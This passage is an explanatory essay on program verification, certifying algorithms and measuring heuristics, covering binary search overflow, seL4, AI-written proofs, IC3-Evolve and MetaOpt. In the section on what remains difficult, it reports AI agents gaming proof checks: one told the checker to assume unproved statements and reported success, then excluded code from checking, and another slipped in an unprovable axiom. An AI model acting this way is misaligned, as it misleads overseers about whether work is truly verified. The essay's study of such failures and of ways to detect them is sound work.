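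Bentley proved a binary search correct in *Programming Pearls* and also tested it. Joshua Bloch, who had written the binary search in Java's standard library, was shocked to learn in 2006 that both versions contained the same error. The Java version had been in use for about nine years before the error broke someone's program.

The error is in the line that computes the midpoint. Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, and the largest possible value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Suppose *low* is 1,500,000,000 and *high* is 1,600,000,000. Their sum, 3,100,000,000, is too large, so it wraps round to a negative number:

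3,100,000,000 − 2³² = −1,194,967,296

Half of that is −597,483,648. No list has a negative position, so Java stops with an error. In C the results are unpredictable.

Step 2 of the proof assumed that *mid* lies between *low* and *high*. This is always true if integers can be any size, but not with the 32-bit integers the program used, because the sum of *low* and *high* can overflow. Bentley's tests were unlikely to reveal this, since the sum can overflow only if the list has more than 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion. Bloch remarks that such a list was inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

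One repair is to compute the midpoint as *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2. With the same numbers, this gives 1,500,000,000 + 50,000,000, and no intermediate result is larger than *high*. Another is to keep the old line and add a precondition that the list has at most 2³⁰ entries, which is enough for any aircraft. Bloch's first repair for C relied on behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

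A proof based on a more accurate model of the machine would have failed and exposed the error. The documentation for SBV, a tool for proving properties of Haskell programs, uses this midpoint calculation as an example. SBV treats the numbers as 32-bit integers and reports the overflow automatically.

Specifications can also leave something out. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a hypothetical program that must find factors *A* and *B* of a number *C*, so that *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the programmer forbids 1, −1 and −14 still qualify. Smith thought computer scientists should stop calling program proofs "correctness" proofs, because they show only that a program is consistent with its specification.

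His more serious example is a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was on its way. Its radar signals had bounced off the rising moon, which the designers had not considered. A proof would probably not have helped, because people who had not thought of the moon would also have left it out of the specification. A proof of the cargo planner's centre-of-gravity routine has the same limitation, since it assumes the weights on the pallet labels are correct.

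### The case that only simple algorithms can be verified

Smith, writing in the same year as Parnas about the same planned missile shield, similarly estimated that proofs could handle programs of at most several hundred lines. The shield would need at least 10 million lines.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a more general objection in 1979. They accepted that people could verify small model programs such as FIND, which finds the *k*th smallest number in a list, and GCD, which computes a greatest common divisor, but denied that large systems were made of such pieces. A program that issues real bills or tickets is full of patches and special cases, and by one estimate they cited, more than half the code in such systems is user interfaces and error messages. They imagined an automatic verifier producing a 20,000-line proof of a 300-line routine, which nobody would read.

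They also pointed out that real programs keep changing. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) cites their warning that proving a program again after a change may take as much work as the first proof. Donaldson spent about twelve years on mathematical verification before turning to randomised testing, largely because he could not get the proofs to scale.

Verification also has a mathematical limit, because most interesting questions about programs with unlimited memory are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. If a routine could always answer this question correctly, a programmer could write a program that applies the routine to its own code, then runs for ever if the answer is "it stops" and stops if the answer is "it runs for ever".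 Either answer would be wrong, so no such routine exists.

Correctness is also undecidable in general. Given any program *P* that needs no input, we can write a second program that runs *P* and then sorts a list correctly. The second program meets the specification for sorting exactly when *P* stops. A tool that could decide for every program whether it sorts correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

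This rules out a tool that accepts every program, always finishes and always gives the right yes-or-no answer. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, as the proof of binary search shows. They can also build tools that sometimes answer "don't know", and simple programs that check a finished proof line by line. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could examine every state a program can reach, but just ten 32-bit variables have 2³²⁰ combinations of values, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. The theorem applies equally to exact algorithms, heuristics and rule bases, so it gives no reason to think that people can verify only algorithms.

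### Verified textbooks, compilers and operating systems

Researchers answered part of the 1979 objection with proof assistants, programs that check each step of a proof as a person builds it, so nobody has to read 20,000 lines. By 2020, researchers had used them to verify many of the algorithms in the standard university textbook by Cormen and colleagues, including well-known methods for finding shortest paths, compressing text and searching for a word in a document. Some of the proofs also covered speed, such as the average number of comparisons that the sorting algorithm quicksort makes.

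Researchers have also applied verification to code in daily use. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that the sorting method in Java's standard library was correct, and found that it could crash.

Two larger projects show what was possible by the end of the 2000s and how much work it took. CompCert is a compiler that translates C into a processor's instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves the meaning of the original program. Donaldson puts the development at 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler itself, 4,000 define the languages involved and 32,000 are the proof. According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), this took about three person-years of work over five years.

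The other project, seL4, is a kernel, the central part of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of C, and its main proofs run to about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof for every line of C. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the labour at about 22 person-years. It also notes that seL4 is deliberately small and leaves complex parts, such as memory management, outside the verified kernel.

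Neither program is a simple algorithm, so the old claim was by then wrong about what people could verify, though it still fairly described what they usually did verify. When the seL4 team added one new feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year, much as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would have predicted. Tools that find proofs automatically need less labour but can be fragile. Amazon's engineers described verified code that could no longer be verified after small, seemingly unrelated edits.

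In *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (2025), Paulson argues that a program can be verified in steps. For a sorting routine, an engineer can prove the two lines of the specification one at a time, then perhaps prove that records with equal keys stay in their original order, and each proof is useful on its own. The engineer may use testing to check whether the routine finishes within a fixed number of milliseconds on a particular machine.

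On this view, no program is ever completely verified. The seL4 project assumes, among other things, that its assembly code, start-up code and hardware are correct. Someone could in principle verify the first two, but any model of the hardware leaves out some of the physics. Paulson adds that people do not find bugs in the verified parts of seL4, and that the purpose of testing verified code is to test the model. This agrees with Bloch's experience, but the tests must be well chosen, because running binary search on short lists, however often, would never have revealed that the model of the integers was wrong.

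### A deadlock in space

The history of NASA's Remote Agent casts doubt on the old claim's implication that heuristics and rules are the troublesome part of a program and conventional code is the safe part. This AI system controlled the Deep Space One probe for two days in 1999, about 60 million miles from Earth. One component planned the probe's activities, another (the executive) carried out the plans, and a third diagnosed faults by reasoning from a model of the spacecraft.

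Menzies and Pecheur (2004) report in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* that NASA had tested Remote Agent extensively for a year, but it froze when it first took control of the probe. Two threads, parts of the executive that run at the same time, had deadlocked, each waiting for the other, so neither could continue. The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when threads carry out their steps in a particular order. Controllers reactivated the system two days later, and it achieved all its objectives.

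The planner's search and the diagnostic model were not at fault. The mistake was in the coordination of threads, which conventional programs need as well, and it is easy to see why testing missed it. Two threads of only ten steps each can interleave in

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

different orders, and each test run tries one of them. The order that caused the deadlock was very unlikely and never occurred during the year of tests.

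Model checking is better suited to such errors. The tool explores every state that a program, or a simplified model of it, can reach, so it does not depend on luck to find a rare order of events. However, the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the program, and simplifying the model may remove the detail that matters. Menzies and Pecheur place model checking near the top of a range that runs from testing to proof. Methods that give firmer answers generally also require more expertise.

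Methods that take less work than a proof can still add a good deal to ordinary tests. Engineers working on the 35,000-line controller of NASA's K9 planetary rover used a tool that checked test runs for suspicious patterns, even when nothing went wrong. It found a flaw in how the controller interpreted plans and a potential deadlock.

### Proofs written by AI

The sceptics' strongest argument was the labour involved, and AI systems now do much of that labour. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured an early stage of this change in *A benchmark for vericoding*. In vericoding, a language model receives a formal specification and writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker accepts or rejects the result. In September 2025, the success rate was 82% in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27% in the proof assistant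 Lean.

Those scores are now out of date, because the models that Donaldson credits with a "step change" in formal proof appeared a few months later. Most of the tasks also concerned only a single function. With the new models' help, Donaldson quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before.

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were verifying whole systems. In the most fully documented case, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, had agents prove properties of xv6, a teaching operating-system kernel that was not designed for verification. The proof is about the compiled program running on a detailed model of the processor, so it does not rely on the compiler being correct. It covers several processor cores running at once, in every possible order, and power failures at any moment. One result is that if a user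 types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or an error message from a permitted list.

| Project | Program verified | Size of the proof development | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, first version | about 6,000 lines | 42,000 lines, including the compiler | about 3 person-years |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | about 200,000 lines, including libraries | about 22 person-years |
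| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | about 1.6 million lines | 102 days, two researchers with AI agents |

The three projects proved different things, so the table is only a rough comparison. The xv6 theorem, for example, does not guarantee that the system will produce any output, or that one process cannot spy on another. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including rented computers. The two researchers, both specialists, typed about 6,000 instructions to the agents and designed most of the abstractions on which the proofs depend, a task they found the agents did badly.

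The proofs uncovered ten bugs in the kernel, several of which resemble the one in Remote Agent. In one, if two processes created and deleted files at the wrong moments, the system could lose track of a file's record on the disk until the next restart.

The work also bears on the objection that programs keep changing. The researchers updated the proofs 26 times for new versions of xv6. Half of the updates they could time took an agent 35 minutes or less, and the slowest took about 12 hours. Most of these changes were smaller than the new feature that took the seL4 team a person-year, but the difference in time is still very large.

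Other projects support the same conclusion. *CompCert4Lean* describes how one researcher directed agents that translated the core of CompCert and its proofs into Lean in about six weeks, although the agents had the original proofs to follow. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library.

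Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, gives one of the few direct comparisons of effort. A junior developer took about six weeks to write an encryption program called FrodoKEM and prove that it was free of run-time errors. With AI agents, the job took about six hours of supervision. Philipp puts the reduction at a factor of 20 to 40, but warns that a single comparison is only illustrative. For most of his programs, the agents proved that there were no run-time errors, but not that the program computes the right result. This limited guarantee still covers overflows like the one in binary search.

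Agents have begun to design the algorithms they verify. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had agents invent optimisation algorithms and prove limits on their expected running time. The agents finished with a checked proof in 12 of 15 runs. Earlier systems for inventing heuristics had only measured performance.

### What remains difficult when proofs are cheap

Proofs still take effort to write. *Vero* (August 2026), a test of whether agents can build entire collections of verified code, found that proof work still separated finished projects from unfinished ones. Some agents were still writing proofs when their time ran out. But as proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification, because a proof checker does not check whether the specification expresses what people wanted.

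Philipp's agents made this kind of mistake with FrodoKEM, which comes in several sizes. They wrote a routine that encoded two bits at a time, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The proof checker accepted it because nobody had required the routine to match the published standard. The error appeared only when the program failed the standard's test cases for the larger sizes. In a program for secure remote login, an agent swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. The program passed every proof but could not exchange encrypted messages with an existing program.

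A specification written by an AI system can also be wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task in which two numbers must have no common divisor greater than 1. One model's specification checked only that the numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. A program that returned such pairs could have passed verification. On a different task, another model wrote a specification that rejected correct answers.

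Agents also sometimes weaken the check instead of completing the proof. When Philipp's agent could not prove certain statements, it told the checker to assume them and reported success. After he forbade this, it excluded pieces of code from checking. During the xv6 work, an agent that could not prove a property of the file system added it as an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. The property was unprovable because the kernel had a bug. An automatic report listing every axiom behind the main theorem revealed the addition.

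Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed a less obvious failure. Their theorem about surviving a crash was empty, because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the disk after every restart. An agent had recorded the problem in its notes, but the notes were long and the researchers had not read them in full. They learned of it late in the project, when they asked whether all the work was finished.

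The proof checker can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions an error in Lean that put the soundness of its checking in doubt. The post still treats a Lean proof as important evidence, but recommends further tests if an AI system wrote the proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes how some researchers now have agents build verified checkers for other proof tools, so that users need to trust less software.

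Someone must therefore read and understand a theorem's statement, which can be a lot of work. For the xv6 theorem about commands such as "echo", the researchers wrote 4,627 lines of definitions, about two-thirds of the length of the kernel. The processor model, which they took from the organisation that maintains the processor's design, adds another 21,000 lines. Changing specifications was also the slowest part of the project, because each change could affect many existing proofs.

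For the cargo planner, an agent could now probably prove with little effort that no plan puts two goods from the forbidden list in the same hold. Somebody would still have to check the list against the regulation.

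## Checking a heuristic's answers instead of the heuristic

If a small second program checks every cargo plan before the loaders see it, nobody has to prove anything about the planner's packing routine. The check doesn't depend on how the routine produced the plan, so programmers can change the routine as often as they like, or let a language model rewrite it. This meets Parnas's condition for using heuristics, because a plan that passes a correct checker is valid whatever choices the routine made.

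Some answers need supporting evidence before anyone can check them. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that supply this evidence. Given an input *x*, a certifying algorithm returns an output *y* and a certificate *w*, and a checker accepts the three only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*. Acceptance shows only that the program was right for that input, so the checker runs again for each new one.

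*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) traces the approach to a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms. In 1991 the library gained a program that decided whether a network of points and lines could be drawn without any lines crossing. Its developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, had tested it on a few networks. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had reported as impossible to draw without crossings, along with such a drawing. They needed some days to find the mistake, and concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way that its users can easily check.

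### Two holds and an odd cycle

McConnell and colleagues begin with the simple problem of whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Dividing incompatible pallets between two holds, as the cargo planner does, is the same problem. The pallets are the points, the holds are the colours, and a line joins any two pallets that must not share a hold.

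Suppose there are five pallets, A to E, and the forbidden pairs are A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E and D–E. Ignoring weight, a certifying algorithm works as follows:

1. Put pallet A in the forward hold.
2. Take each placed pallet in turn, put its unplaced partners in the other hold, and record which pallet sent them there. A sends B and C aft, B sends D forward, and C sends E forward. (If some pallets have no chain of forbidden pairs linking them to A, start again from one of those.)
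3. Look at every forbidden pair. If none shares a hold, return the assignment. Otherwise, take a pair that does and follow the records back from both pallets until the two trails meet.

Here D and E are both forward. D's trail leads through B to A, and E's leads through C to A. Together with the pair D–E, the trails form the five-link cycle A–B–D–E–C–A, which the algorithm returns as its certificate.

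The cycle always has an odd number of links. Pallets alternate between holds along each trail, so two pallets in the same hold are either both an even number of links from the meeting point or both an odd number. Either way, the two trails have an even number of links in total, and the link between the offending pair adds one more.

An odd cycle rules out every assignment. If A is forward, then B must be aft, D forward, E aft and C forward, but C must not travel with A. Without the pair D–E, there would be no odd cycle, and the algorithm would return an assignment with A, D and E forward and B and C aft.

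Given an assignment, the checker confirms that every pallet has exactly one hold and that no forbidden pair shares one. Given a cycle, it confirms that every link is on the list of forbidden pairs, that the last link returns to the start, and that the number of links is odd. Anyone who understands why an odd cycle rules out a valid assignment can trust a "no" without knowing the harder half of the theorem, which is that every impossible case contains an odd cycle.

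This also makes testing easier, because testers can run the program on any input and see whether the checker accepts the result, without knowing the right answer beforehand. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory course.

### A checker for cargo plans

A cargo plan usually serves as its own certificate, since anyone can add up the weights. The exception is balance during unloading, which depends on the order in which the crew release the pallets. The plan must therefore list the unloading stages and name the pallets that leave at each one. The checker can then be very short:

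```
accept the plan only if:
    every pallet on the cargo list is in exactly one place:
        the forward hold, the aft hold or left behind
    the plan contains no other pallets
    every loaded pallet leaves in exactly one stage
    the pallets in each hold weigh at most 10,000 kg in total
    no hold contains two kinds of goods from the forbidden list
    at take-off and after every stage, if any cargo remains:
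        13,500 * weight <= moment <= 14,800 * weight
```

In the last line, *weight* is the total weight of the remaining cargo in kilograms, and *moment* is the sum of each pallet's weight times its distance from the nose in millimetres. The line is the centre-of-gravity formula with both sides multiplied by the weight, so an empty aircraft cannot cause a division by zero, and nothing needs rounding if the weights and distances are whole numbers. Overflow isn't a danger either, because once a plan has passed the weight test, no number in the balance test exceeds 14,800 × 20,000, or 296 million, which is far below the limit at which binary search failed.

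| Plan | Centre of gravity at take-off | After the first stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pallets, 8 t forward and 9 t aft; a 4 t and a 3 t pallet leave together | 14.4 m | 15.2 m | Rejected |
| Six pallets, 10 t in each hold; a 3 t forward pallet leaves first | 14.0 m | 15.1 m | Rejected |
| Six pallets, 10 t in each hold; two equal pallets, one from each hold, leave at every stage | 14.0 m | 14.0 m | Accepted |

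The packing routine's original five-pallet plan fails the check for every unloading order unless the crew release the whole cargo at once.

The checker must read the weights from its own copy of the cargo list. If it took them from the plan, a bug that halved a pallet's weight could let an overloaded hold pass the check. McConnell and colleagues recommend either giving the checker a private copy of the input or preventing the main program from altering it.

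Even a short checker can be wrong. In the matching problem, the task is to form as many pairs as possible without using any point twice. Alkassar and colleagues mention a published checker for this problem that never tested whether a point had been used twice. They rewrote the checker in C and proved it correct, along with the theorem behind its certificates. The proof was feasible because the checker was much simpler than the program it checked.

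### Proofs that no solution exists

When the planner reports "this cargo does not fit", there is no plan to inspect, but sometimes there is a short reason to check. For example, three 6-tonne pallets are within the aircraft's 20-tonne limit, but no two of them fit in one hold. Another is an odd cycle of forbidden pairs. For an arbitrary cargo there may be no short reason, and then the program has to record its reasoning in enough detail for a checker to follow.

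SAT solvers do this routinely. These programs take a logical formula whose variables can be true or false, and either find values that make the formula true or report that none exist. Engineers translate many planning and circuit-design problems into such formulas. A program can check a solution by putting the values into the formula and evaluating it, but it needs a proof to check that no solution exists.

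A small example from *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* can be put in terms of pallets. The formula consists of four clauses, all of which must be true:

1. Pallet 1 is forward or pallet 2 is forward.
2. Pallet 1 is forward or pallet 2 is not forward.
3. Pallet 1 is not forward or pallet 2 is forward.
4. Pallet 1 is not forward or pallet 2 is not forward.

Clauses 1 and 4 put the pallets in different holds, perhaps because their contents are incompatible. Clauses 2 and 3 put them in the same hold, perhaps because they belong to one shipment. The solver's proof adds two lines, each with hints that name the earlier clauses to use:

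5. Pallet 1 is forward (hints 1, 2). Suppose it isn't. Clause 1 then puts pallet 2 forward, which makes clause 2 false.
6. Contradiction (hints 5, 3, 4). Clause 5 puts pallet 1 forward, clause 3 then puts pallet 2 forward, and clause 4 is false.

The checker follows the hints and never has to search. Real proofs work the same way but can be enormous. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, re-solved a known geometry problem to test a checking tool. The theorem is that among any 30 points in the plane, with no three in a line, some six form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The computation had 312,418 cases, and the proofs came to 174 terabytes. The tool checked each proof as the solver produced it, so nobody had to store the proofs. In a sample of the runs, checking took about a quarter as much processor time as solving.

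The time and memory needed to check a proof depend heavily on its format. For the largest case in *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026), a study of a problem in algebra, one checker would have needed more than 50 days for a proof without hints, and another ran out of memory. A different solver wrote a proof with hints, which took a formally verified checker 50 minutes.

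Checking still takes a lot of time and memory for some optimisation problems. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) is about a solver that looks for the best solution and must also prove that no better one exists. Writing the proof typically added 19% to the solving time, but checking it typically took 43 times as long as solving. The checker finished 485 of the 695 proofs and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

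When answers can be checked quickly enough, people can use solvers whose code nobody has read. The annual SAT Competition requires certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers in its main track and in a separate category for AI-generated solvers (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*). Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had an AI agent write solvers for 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37 each. On a score that combines speed with the number of formulas solved, these solvers did 12 times better on average than the best of four competition winners, but only 5 times better when the score included checking time. For one family, including checking time turned a 917-fold advantage into a disadvantage of more than threefold, because the agent had found a fast way to write proofs that were very slow to check.

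The checking programs also have bugs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports that a widely used checker accepted a final "contradiction" line with no hints, so it could certify that a formula had no solution when it had one. Another checker read the number −010 as −8. One solver ignored commands that withdrew earlier assumptions, then produced a valid proof about the wrong problem. Formally verified checkers guard against accepting invalid proofs, as the first checker did. The paper describes a verified checker, written by AI agents, that matched the speed of the fastest unverified one on a single processor thread.

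### IC3-Evolve: letting a language model rewrite the heuristics

*IC3-Evolve* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a program that is full of heuristics. The program implements IC3, a method for deciding whether a digital circuit can ever reach a forbidden state. If the circuit can, IC3 returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps leading to that state, which a simulator can replay. If the circuit can't, IC3 returns an invariant much like the ones used to prove loops correct.

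For example, suppose a counter starts at 0, adds 2 at every tick, returns to 0 after 6, and must never reach 5. The invariant "the value is even" proves that it never will, because it is true at the start, every tick leaves it true, and 5 isn't even. The statement "the value is not 5" wouldn't work as an invariant, because it allows 3, and the next tick would turn 3 into 5. Finding a suitable invariant for a real circuit can take a very long search, but a checker only has to confirm that the invariant meets those three conditions.

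Heuristics decide which states IC3 examines next, how broadly it generalises from each one, and how long it persists with an approach that isn't working. These choices should affect only the speed, but a careless edit can break the reasoning as well. IC3-Evolve therefore changes the program in small steps:

1. One AI agent proposes a short patch, usually confined to a single part of the program, with a prediction of its effect.
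2. A second agent builds the patched program and runs it on 100 test circuits, with a limit of 30 minutes each.
3. A simulator replays every counterexample, and an independent checker tests every invariant. A single failure rejects the patch, however fast it is.
4. If the patch passes and improves performance, it becomes the starting point for the next round. Otherwise the system returns to the last accepted version.

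Miao and colleagues ran 200 rounds with GPT-5-Codex, a model from 2025. One accepted patch made the program skip parts of the proof where its recent attempts had repeatedly failed, which reduced the number of circuits that timed out from 25 to 22. The finished program is ordinary code that runs without a language model.

| Program | Solved of 100 circuits used in development | Solved of 100 unseen circuits | Solved of 302 industrial circuits |
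|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 75 | 75 | 187 |
| Starting program with a newer SAT solver | 85 | 85 | 198 |
| ABC, an established checker | 86 | 88 | 185 |
| rIC3, winner of the 2024 and 2025 hardware-checking competitions | 86 | 89 | 182 |
| IC3-Evolve | 92 | 94 | 225 |

The second row is the fairest baseline because it uses the newer SAT solver, as IC3-Evolve does. On the unseen circuits, that solver accounts for ten of the 19 extra successes and the new heuristics for the other nine. On industrial circuits, all of the gain came from safety proofs, which rose from 160 to 189. Counterexamples fell from 38 to 36, so the new heuristics would not help an engineer who mainly looks for bugs in circuits like these.

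The strongest case for the independent checks comes from rounds 93 and 94, when the agent proposed a new way of discarding learned clauses that appeared to solve nine more circuits. Selection based on performance alone would have adopted the patch, but it was rejected because its certificates failed the checks.

These checks cover only the answers the program gave on the test circuits, so an accepted patch could still cause a wrong answer on another circuit. Miao and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the checks as a guarantee of correctness. Green and colleagues found an error of this kind when they ran their specialist solvers on unfamiliar formulas. One solver read its input in 64-kilobyte blocks and lost a minus sign that fell at the end of a block, and the proof checker caught the resulting wrong answer. Users of IC3-Evolve can get the same protection by continuing to check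 its certificates after development ends.

### Where checking answers stops working

An answer can pass every check and still be poor, like the plan that leaves all the cargo on the ground. Korf (2014), in *How Do You Know Your Search Algorithm and Code Are Correct?*, recommends a separate program to check each solution a search returns, but points out that the quality of non-optimal solutions is harder to verify. Occasionally a simple bound is enough to judge a solution's quality. If the cargo weighs 23 tonnes and the aircraft can carry 20, no plan can leave less than 3 tonnes behind.

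Other problems have no convenient certificate. If the aircraft had three holds instead of two, an assignment of pallets would be just as easy to check, but nobody knows a type of certificate for "no assignment exists" that is always short, and most computer scientists doubt there is one. McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program can in principle be made to certify its answers, but their construction requires a proof that the program is correct, which the checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

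Expert judgement is even harder to check. No formula could have confirmed that MYCIN chose the right antibiotics, and somebody has to weigh a pallet to check the diagnosis that it is heavier than labelled. Checking answers therefore works well for many heuristics but helps much less with encoded knowledge. The load checker itself relies on the list of forbidden pairs of goods, so it can't detect that a pair is missing.

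A checker, like a proof, is only as good as its specification, and this one still depends on the labels giving the correct weights. Writing a checker can at least reveal such assumptions. Mehlhorn and Näher were designing one for LEDA when they discovered that a program for analysing networks relied on the unstated assumption that every point had at least one line attached.

### What to do with a rejected answer

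When the checker rejects a plan, the loaders have none, so the designers must decide beforehand what happens next. The cargo planner could try packing the pallets in a different order, then run a slower, more thorough search. If both fail, a loader could make the plan by hand. Every replacement plan must pass the same checker. If the planner must produce a plan within 30 seconds, the first packing attempt has to finish early enough to leave time for the check and a second attempt.

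As a last resort, the aircraft can stay empty, which is safe but expensive. Similarly, a SAT solver can answer "unknown", and the user can then try another solver. Green and colleagues found that most of the specialist solvers they tested gave this answer quickly when they received formulas of the wrong kind. Software that is flying an aircraft can't simply stop, so its designers need a simpler controller, verified in advance, that takes over while it can still recover the aircraft.

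Somebody should also record and investigate the rejections. If a planner's packing routine always fails but the backup produces an acceptable plan every time, the failure might go unnoticed for months. The fault may also lie outside the heuristic. Green and colleagues saw the checker reject answers in seven combinations of solver and formula family, and six of these were false alarms caused by a bug in a program that prepared the proofs for checking.

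## Measuring how good and how bad a heuristic can be

The checker for cargo plans accepts any plan within the limits, even one that needlessly leaves a pallet behind. Engineers can use three methods to measure how often the packing routine does this, and how badly.

| Method | What it establishes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved bound | A limit on how poor any answer can be | The heuristic is simple enough to analyse, and the guarantee must cover every input |
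| Search for bad inputs | Particular inputs on which the heuristic does badly | Nobody has a useful bound, or the known bound depends on inputs that never occur in practice |
| Controlled experiment | How performance changes with the kind of input and with each part of the heuristic | Engineers want to choose between designs or improve one |

### A proved bound for the packing rule

The bin-packing problem is to fit a set of items into as few containers of equal capacity as possible. The standard heuristic, first fit decreasing, takes the largest items first and puts each into the first container with room, as the planner's packing routine does. Unlike that routine, it opens a new container when none has room. For the planner's six pallets, of 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 tonnes, it uses three 10-tonne containers where two are enough.

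The heuristic uses at most twice the smallest possible number of containers, OPT. This weak bound takes only a few lines to prove. At most one container can end up half full or less. If there were two, the first item in the later one would have fitted in the earlier one, and the heuristic would have put it there. So if the heuristic uses *k* containers, at least *k* − 1 are more than half full, and the items would completely fill more than (*k* − 1)/2 containers. Every packing needs at least that many, so OPT is greater than (*k* − 1)/2. This means *k* is less than 2 × OPT + 1, and since both are whole numbers, *k* is at most 2 × OPT.

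This proof never uses the sorting, so it holds for items in any order. Sorting gives a better bound, but one that is much harder to prove. According to Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, György Dósa established the exact bound in 2007, after decades of work by others:

containers used ≤ (11/9) × OPT + 6/9

| Fewest containers possible | Limit for first fit decreasing |
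|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 100 | 122 |

The six pallets are therefore a worst case for loads that fit in two containers. Their ratio of 3 to 2 is well above 11/9 because the added 6/9 matters a lot when the numbers are small. For large loads, the heuristic uses at most about 22% more containers than necessary.

One bad case reveals little about typical performance. If one of the 4s weighed 3, the heuristic would pack 4, 3 and 3 in one container and 3, 3 and 3 in the other, which is optimal. We have to examine real loads to learn how often they resemble the bad case. The bound also applies only to the number of containers. The aircraft always has two holds and the airline cares about how many pallets are left behind, so the airline would need a different theorem.

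### MetaOpt: searching for the worst input

Many heuristics in daily use have no proved bound. Microsoft uses one called demand pinning to route traffic on its wide-area network. Any demand up to a threshold takes the shortest path, and an optimiser then routes the larger demands together. This saves time when most demands are small.

Namyar and colleagues give a small example in which the heuristic performs badly. The links from A to B and from B to C can each carry 100 units, and a detour from A to C that avoids B can carry 50. Customers want to send 100 units from A to B, 100 from B to C and 50 from A to C. With a threshold of 50, the heuristic sends the A-to-C demand through B. Each main link then has room for only 50 more units, and the network carries 150 in total. If the A-to-C demand took the detour, the network would carry all 250.

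To find such cases in large networks, Namyar and colleagues built a tool called MetaOpt. The user describes the heuristic, the best possible method and the permitted inputs in mathematical form. MetaOpt then looks for the input *I* that maximises

best result for *I* − heuristic's result for *I*

The two results are themselves answers to optimisation problems, and standard solvers cannot handle one optimisation inside another. Merging them into a single problem would also fail, because the solver would increase the difference by choosing terrible routes that the real heuristic would never use. MetaOpt therefore replaces the heuristic's optimisation step with equations and inequalities that only its true answers satisfy. The best method needs no such replacement, because maximising the difference already means finding routes for it that carry as much traffic as possible.

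For large networks, MetaOpt also restricts each demand to a few values, such as zero, the threshold and the maximum. It divides the network into clusters, finds demands within each cluster that make the heuristic perform badly, and then adds demands between clusters. These shortcuts can miss the worst input, so the true worst case may be worse than the reported one.

Namyar and colleagues tested demand pinning and a second heuristic, POP, which randomly divides the demands into groups and gives each group an equal share of every link. The table shows the largest difference they found in traffic carried, as a percentage of total link capacity.

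| Network | Nodes | Demand pinning | POP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogentco | 197 | 33.9% | 20.8% |
| Uninett2010 | 74 | 28.4% | 20.2% |
| B4 | 12 | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Abilene | 10 | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| SWAN | 8 | 2.3% | 22.1% |

An engineer who tested demand pinning only on SWAN would have thought it nearly harmless. The large gaps also don't depend on implausible traffic. When the researchers allowed large demands only between nearby nodes, as in real networks, the gap on Cogentco barely fell, from 33.9% to 33.4%.

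Many of the bad inputs contained demands just below the threshold that ran between distant nodes and used up capacity on many links. This led to a modified heuristic that pins a small demand only if its path is short, which had a gap 12.5 times smaller. Running demand pinning and POP side by side and keeping the better answer reduced the gap on Cogentco by only 6%, because MetaOpt found inputs that were bad for both.

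MetaOpt can analyse packing heuristics too. For loads that fit in six containers, it found the known example in which first fit decreasing uses eight, and proved that the heuristic never uses more than eight for such loads. It can also account for practical limits that the general theorem ignores. With item sizes measured to a hundredth of a container, the worst result it found was still eight containers for at most 20 items, and seven for at most 14.

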